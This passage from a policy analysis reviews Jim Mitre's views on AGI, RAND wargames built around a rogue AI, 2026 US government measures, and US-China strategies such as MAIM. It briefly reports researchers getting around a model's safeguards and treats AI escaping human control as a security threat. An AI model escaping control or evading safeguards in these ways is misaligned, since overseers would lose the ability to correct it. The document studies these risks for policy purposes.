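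That last finding is weaker support for Mitre than it looks, because the design of the game helped to produce it. RAND set out to learn which capabilities and "playbooks" players wanted, and gave them a disaster for which they had neither. Almost anyone would ask for a plan in those circumstances. The players were also less senior than the format suggests. Of the 50 people across the four sessions, 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere, and only the fourth session consisted entirely of current or former officials.

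The game cannot show how likely a rogue AI is, because its designers decided that there would be one. It also cannot show that a backup system or a channel to Beijing would work. It is much better at showing which facts a decision depends on, and its finding that attribution matters is useful. Smith and colleagues sensibly propose repeating the scenario with players who can trace the attack quickly, to see how much that helps.

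The third report, *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* (Anton Shenk, Richard Girven, Gregory Smith and Tobias Sytsma, November 2026), turns from war to two other scenarios, one about an economic crisis and the other about business and civil society. It draws on 26 games played between April 2025 and May 2026 by people from government, business and civil society. Players in nearly every game warned that AGI could displace whole categories of workers, and the report concludes that the disruption could outpace every tool the government now has.

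Players' fears are weak evidence about future unemployment, but they point to something Mitre's requests leave out. All three requests concern national security, and an agency could fully carry them out without preparing for millions of people to lose their jobs in the same year.

### What the government did in 2026

The US government has made the most progress on Mitre's first request. In June 2026 President Donald Trump signed an executive order telling agencies to develop a framework for evaluating advanced models' cyber capabilities, as IANS's *AI cyber risks, China concerns dominate US hearing* reported. The framework is voluntary and would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, according to *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an October analysis by the legal publication Lawfare. Thirty days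 may be enough to discover that a model is dangerous but, judging by Anthropic's ledger, is very little time to repair the flaws the model can find.

The order also helps with the second request by expanding access to advanced models for the government and operators of critical infrastructure. But in March, after Anthropic asked for restrictions on the use of its models, the Pentagon had declared the company a risk to its supply chain, as Rasser recounts in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that firms using Anthropic's models could no longer do business with the department. The dispute made it harder for operators to try some of the best models available.

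The government's handling of a possible emergency that June is the strongest evidence for Mitre's third request. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to provide two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to any foreign person, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic concluded that it could comply only by switching the models off for everyone, and the public did not get Fable 5 back for 18 days. According to Rasser, the order was rushed. Amazon's researchers had reportedly found a way around the models' safeguards, Amazon's chief executive told the treasury secretary, and the letter to Anthropic went out within about a day.

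The government acted quickly, which counts in its favour. If the weakness was as dangerous as officials feared, 18 days offline may have been a small loss. But the government had no standard way to check Amazon's claim and no milder remedy ready. It used export law, although lawyers dispute whether a foreigner who sends a question to a computer in America has received an export. Rasser wants Congress to create an agency that reviews the security of advanced models and has emergency powers designed for this purpose. That would give Mitre's third request the legal authority and responsible official it lacks.

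The measures of autumn 2026 mostly concern the companies' own precautions. On 29 September Trump and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments named after the administration's term for all AI. Six companies have since agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Auditors could improve the government's understanding of the technology if their findings reach officials, but they would not help get AI to military operators.

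Neither the accord nor the task force that Trump announced on 4 October has produced a public plan for a loss of control of AI or a surprise from China. Outsiders couldn't see any classified plan, and neither could most of the companies that would have to help carry it out. The task force is a natural choice to write a plan because its leader, Jay Clayton, is also the director of national intelligence, and his agencies would have to work out whether an attack came from China or from an AI.

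## What is his position on competition with China?

Jim Mitre wants the United States to compete hard with China over AI and to cooperate with it on a few shared dangers. He has not said how much risk a lead over China is worth, or when the United States should slow down.

Mitre gave his fullest account in July 2025, in an article for *Foreign Affairs* with Colin Kahl, a former head of policy at the Pentagon. *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, a shorter version for RAND's newsletter, calls the popular picture of a sprint to AGI "dangerously incomplete".

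### Five races

Kahl and Mitre describe five AI races between the United States and China. One is to invent the most capable AI. Three others are to bring AI into the armed forces and intelligence agencies, to spread it through the economy, and to supply other countries with chips, data centres and technical standards. The last is a "race to the bottom" on safety, which both countries should want to avoid.

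American companies lead in invention by only months, and Kahl and Mitre consider the US position in the other races far weaker. China can direct commercial firms to help its armed forces, while the Pentagon buys slowly and lacks early access to the newest models. China also installs more industrial robots than any other country and offers poorer countries subsidised AI that is "good enough". Kahl and Mitre write that being first "may not prove decisive" as the best models become easier to obtain.

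This extends the argument about adoption that Mitre took from Horowitz. But Mitre also told the Senate that a wonder weapon could upset the military balance in important regions. The two concerns compete for money, since a government would favour the leading laboratories if it mainly feared a sudden weapon and spend more on factories and training if it mainly feared slow decline.

Kahl and Mitre want the US government to help laboratories get computing power and energy, enforce strict export controls on advanced chips, and protect research from spies. They also want it to subsidise AI in manufacturing, help pay for data centres in developing countries, and retrain workers who lose their jobs to automation, which Mitre's three requests to the Senate did not cover.

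Mitre is not neutral about racing, but he does not say whether the United States should slow down if its lead grows or its models begin to misbehave, or whether it should seek a treaty that limits AGI. He wants a plan in case "the Chinese get ahead", but has not said whether it should involve catching up, sabotage or negotiation.

### Is there a race to win?

Many people in Washington would say more simply that the US needs to win. Foreign Affairs' *The Real AI Race* opens with two examples. Trump issued an executive order on sustaining America's "global AI dominance", and David Sacks, who was then the White House's AI adviser, cited the need to win when he defended selling advanced chips to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates.

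The best argument for trying to win outright is that a lead could compound. The Washington Examiner's *AI is America's strategic asset China plans to dominate* warns that "Falling behind may mean never catching up." If AI helps researchers build better AI, the country with the best model improves fastest, and a three-month lead could grow to a year. Chinese models have not fallen behind in this way so far, but the effect would be strongest once AI did most of the research.

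Others think the United States has misunderstood the contest. McDonald and Burrows, in *America is Running the Wrong AI Race*, argue that the ability to deploy AI at scale matters far more than having the most powerful model. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* describes Chinese policymakers as more interested in efficient models and widespread use than in AGI. Spending is also lopsided. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion in 2026, while Alibaba, one of China's largest AI companies, planned to spend about $53 billion over three years.

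American technology companies have used talk of a race with China to resist regulation, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. In 2018, for example, Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting work on facial recognition would leave the United States behind China. A self-interested warning can still be true, but officials should check it before relaxing a safety rule in response.

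Kahl and Mitre avoid much of this criticism because three of their five races concern the use of AI. But they are wrong to call all of them races. An American hospital that adopts a better diagnostic tool benefits even if Chinese hospitals adopt it sooner. One country's gain has to be the other's loss in only a few areas, mostly military ones.

### How a false belief could start a crisis

Mitre warned the senators that nations' beliefs about AGI "could become as critical as the technology itself", and that even a false belief could lead to a crisis.

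If a Chinese laboratory stopped publishing its research and doubled its use of electricity, American officials might not know whether it was close to AGI or training an ordinary model. Fearing the worst, they might put their cyber forces on alert. Chinese officials, unable to tell whether the alert was defensive, might then move their best chips to a hidden site, which the Americans would take as proof that they were right. Both governments would then have a reason to strike first, even though nobody had AGI.

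Good intelligence reduces this danger less than one might expect. If the rival really were close to AGI in only 50 of 1,000 suspicious episodes, and analysts judged 90 per cent of cases correctly, they would raise 45 correct alarms and 95 false ones, so about two alarms in three would be false. A president who thought a Chinese AGI would be fatal might still act on a one-in-three chance that the alarm was correct.

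Preventive attack is one of the six paths that Mitre and his *Bulletin* co-authors judged unlikely to lead directly to a major war, according to RAND's summary. That judgement is more reassuring about deliberate war between nuclear powers than about a secret cyberattack on a data centre, which a leader might order because it seemed safe.

### What the Perry World House authors dispute

Mitre put these questions to other people in the September 2025 volume, which RAND commissioned with Perry World House, a global affairs centre at the University of Pennsylvania. The editors wanted to know how competition for AGI would affect international security. In their introduction to the papers by Kreps and colleagues, they ask whether the danger comes from AGI itself or from the uncertainty before it arrives, whether AGI would undo nuclear deterrence, and whether arms control could help. They let each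 author define AGI, so some of the disagreements are partly due to different definitions.

Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, thinks the most dangerous period is the one before AGI, when governments cannot tell what their rivals have. She would move through it quickly, provided governments can see one another's progress. AGI might then calm crises by helping leaders predict how an opponent would interpret their actions. She expected full AGI to take another 15 to 30 years.

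Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, thinks speed is the problem. He predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. He points out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all have policies that let them relax their safeguards if competitors do. Companies used to hold some models back for months, but by 2025 outside testers often had only days or weeks to test them. Brundage has the stronger case, because Kreps's plan needs openness, and she concedes that a state seeking an advantage may prefer secrecy. Moving fast also gives rivals less time to understand what they see.

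In a reply to Mitre and Predd, James Fearon says he thinks neither wonder weapons nor systemic shifts are likely enough to justify an intense arms race or a pre-emptive attack. Even with AGI, an attacker would have to find submarines, mobile launchers and hidden bombs all at once, in an operation it could never test. The defender could add decoys or smuggle a bomb into the attacker's country. North Korea has about 2 per cent of China's population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to invade. Fearon worries more about amateurs with biological weapons and about propaganda that destroys trust, and he takes no position on AI that escapes control.

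Fearon's argument about conquering a nuclear power is convincing, but it does not rule out Mitre's concern about particular regions. Fearon accepts that better targeting could help China disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan. A weapon that decided Taiwan's fate would matter a great deal even if it could not threaten the survival of the United States.

Karl Mueller of RAND is more concerned with what leaders believe, because a government that wrongly thinks its rival is about to disarm it may still attack. He describes three ways to discourage such an attack: protecting AI facilities, threatening retaliation, and reassuring the rival that it will be safe. These can conflict, since a data centre left exposed to reassure China is also easier to destroy. Mueller advises the leading country not to exaggerate what AGI will do for its armed forces, although he recognises that companies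 looking for investors have a strong incentive to do so. He also suggests that China may be content to let America develop AGI first, then copy the technology and use it better.

The arms control scholars Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that ordinary treaties would fail because military and civilian AI look alike. Inspectors could tell them apart only by examining code and data that would reveal a country's secrets. Vaynman and Volpe propose a "cartel" of leading states and companies that would make military AI recognisable, for instance with digital watermarks or separate hardware. They admit that this could work only if the first country to reach AGI did not gain a massive advantage from striking first. Their plan would therefore fail if AGI gave one country the kind of wonder weapon that Mitre describes.

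The editors understate one dispute when they write that the authors broadly agree on the limits of traditional arms control. Brundage wants a system modelled partly on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Vaynman and Volpe call that idea "fundamentally flawed" for large AI models. Brundage would begin with chips, which inspectors can count without reading any code, but he accepts that checking what the chips are doing is much harder.

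Mitre signed the introduction with the other four editors. It asks whether states should hurry or be cautious, and does not answer.

### Could both countries hold back?

In August 2025, Michael Chase and William Marcellino of RAND examined how each of Mitre and Predd's five problems would affect relations between the United States and China. Their paper, excerpted in Longterm Wiki's *Incentives for U.S.-China Conflict, Competition, and Cooperation*, links the risk of conflict to wonder weapons and changes in the balance of power. They see reasons to cooperate over autonomous AI that sets off a crisis and terrorists with new weapons, because neither country could manage those dangers alone. Both would also want to avoid an accidental war. They recommend expert working groups and "Track 1.5" talks, in which officials meet alongside outside specialists.

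Kahl and Mitre propose something close to this. They want Washington and Beijing to start by sharing information about AI accidents and good safety practice, and they cite the rules that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on during the nuclear arms race. Such cooperation would be useful but would not settle who may build AGI or how fast.

A shared danger doesn't guarantee cooperation, because each side may gain by cheating. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the contest as a prisoner's dilemma. The two countries' economies would grow the most if both cooperated, but in the paper's basic game they end up sabotaging each other.

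Some made-up growth figures show why. If both countries cooperate, each gets 5 points. If both sabotage, each gets 2. If only one sabotages, it gets 6 and the other gets 0. The United States therefore does better by sabotaging, whether China cooperates (6 instead of 5) or sabotages (2 instead of 0). The same is true for China, so both sabotage and get 2, although each would have got 5 if both had cooperated.

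Root then adds wonder weapons, pre-emptive strikes and repeated play, and finds that each makes the competition worse. The result for repeated play is surprising, because players who will meet again can usually punish cheating. This may be because a country that expects a decisive breakthrough does not expect its rival to get another turn.

His last version is more hopeful because it adds risks that both countries share, such as misuse or AI that acts against its makers' intentions. These shared risks could make cooperation possible. In the made-up example, suppose each act of sabotage also lowers both countries' scores by 3 points because it makes a disaster more likely. Each country then does better by cooperating, whatever its rival does. If the rival cooperates, sabotage brings 3 points and cooperation brings 5. If the rival sabotages, sabotage brings minus 4 and cooperation brings minus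 3.

The result depends on what leaders believe about the danger. A government that dismisses loss of control as science fiction still has its original incentives, so persuading Beijing and Washington that the risk is real may do more for cooperation than another promise of restraint.

The two governments made a small start in November 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons. That was an easy promise, since neither leader had much to gain by giving up control. Trump and Xi held talks on AI in May 2026. By Kahl and Mitre's standard, those talks succeeded if each government would now warn the other about a dangerous AI accident.

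### Threaten the rival or prepare to survive?

The best-known proposal for keeping the race stable is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), from the March 2025 strategy by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang. Under MAIM, a country that tried to gain sole control of superintelligence could expect its rivals to sabotage the project, so no country would try. Rivals might secretly spoil a training run or, at the extreme, physically attack data centres. The name recalls mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off of the Cold War.

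Michael Mazarr and his RAND colleagues Iskander Rehman and Mueller published a critique the same month. Mazarr repeats their main objections in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. Neither country could destroy hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons, so the threat is hard to believe. Neither would know when to attack, because no clear line separates an acceptable model from an intolerable one. The threat might also speed up the race, since a country that reached superintelligence quickly enough could block the attack.

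Mazarr also thinks MAIM would have the opposite effect from Cold War nuclear deterrence, because it would keep both sides constantly ready for the kind of first strike that deterrence made pointless.

Hendrycks and Adam Khoja have since published a reply to critics. The original proposal already contained part of an answer, because spoiling a training run does not require missiles or hundreds of targets. But a victim that mistakes secret sabotage for a software fault will start the run again, and one that suspects the wrong country may retaliate against it. The objection about when to attack is harder to answer. It is close to Mitre's own warning about miscalculation, though he did not co-write the critique.

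Mazarr would replace the threats with a strategy he calls Resilient Equilibrium. The United States and China would promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, watch each other closely, and keep investing so that neither fell far behind. Above all, they would make sure their data centres, power supplies and other vital systems could survive an attack. His plan assumes that superintelligence will arrive in many uneven steps. That assumption looked weaker by November 2026, when Croxton reported that AI was already speeding up research. If progress became sudden, the promise not to attack would be hardest to keep when it mattered most.

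Frelinger and Mueller's AGI Rideout strategy of April 2026 depends less on how fast AI improves. It aims to make American AI harder to knock out and to have the armed forces develop ways of countering an enemy's new AI weapons as they appear, not to win the race or slow it. The ability to counter those weapons would be useful whether China was ahead or behind, and would give Mitre's plan for a Chinese lead some of the content it lacks.
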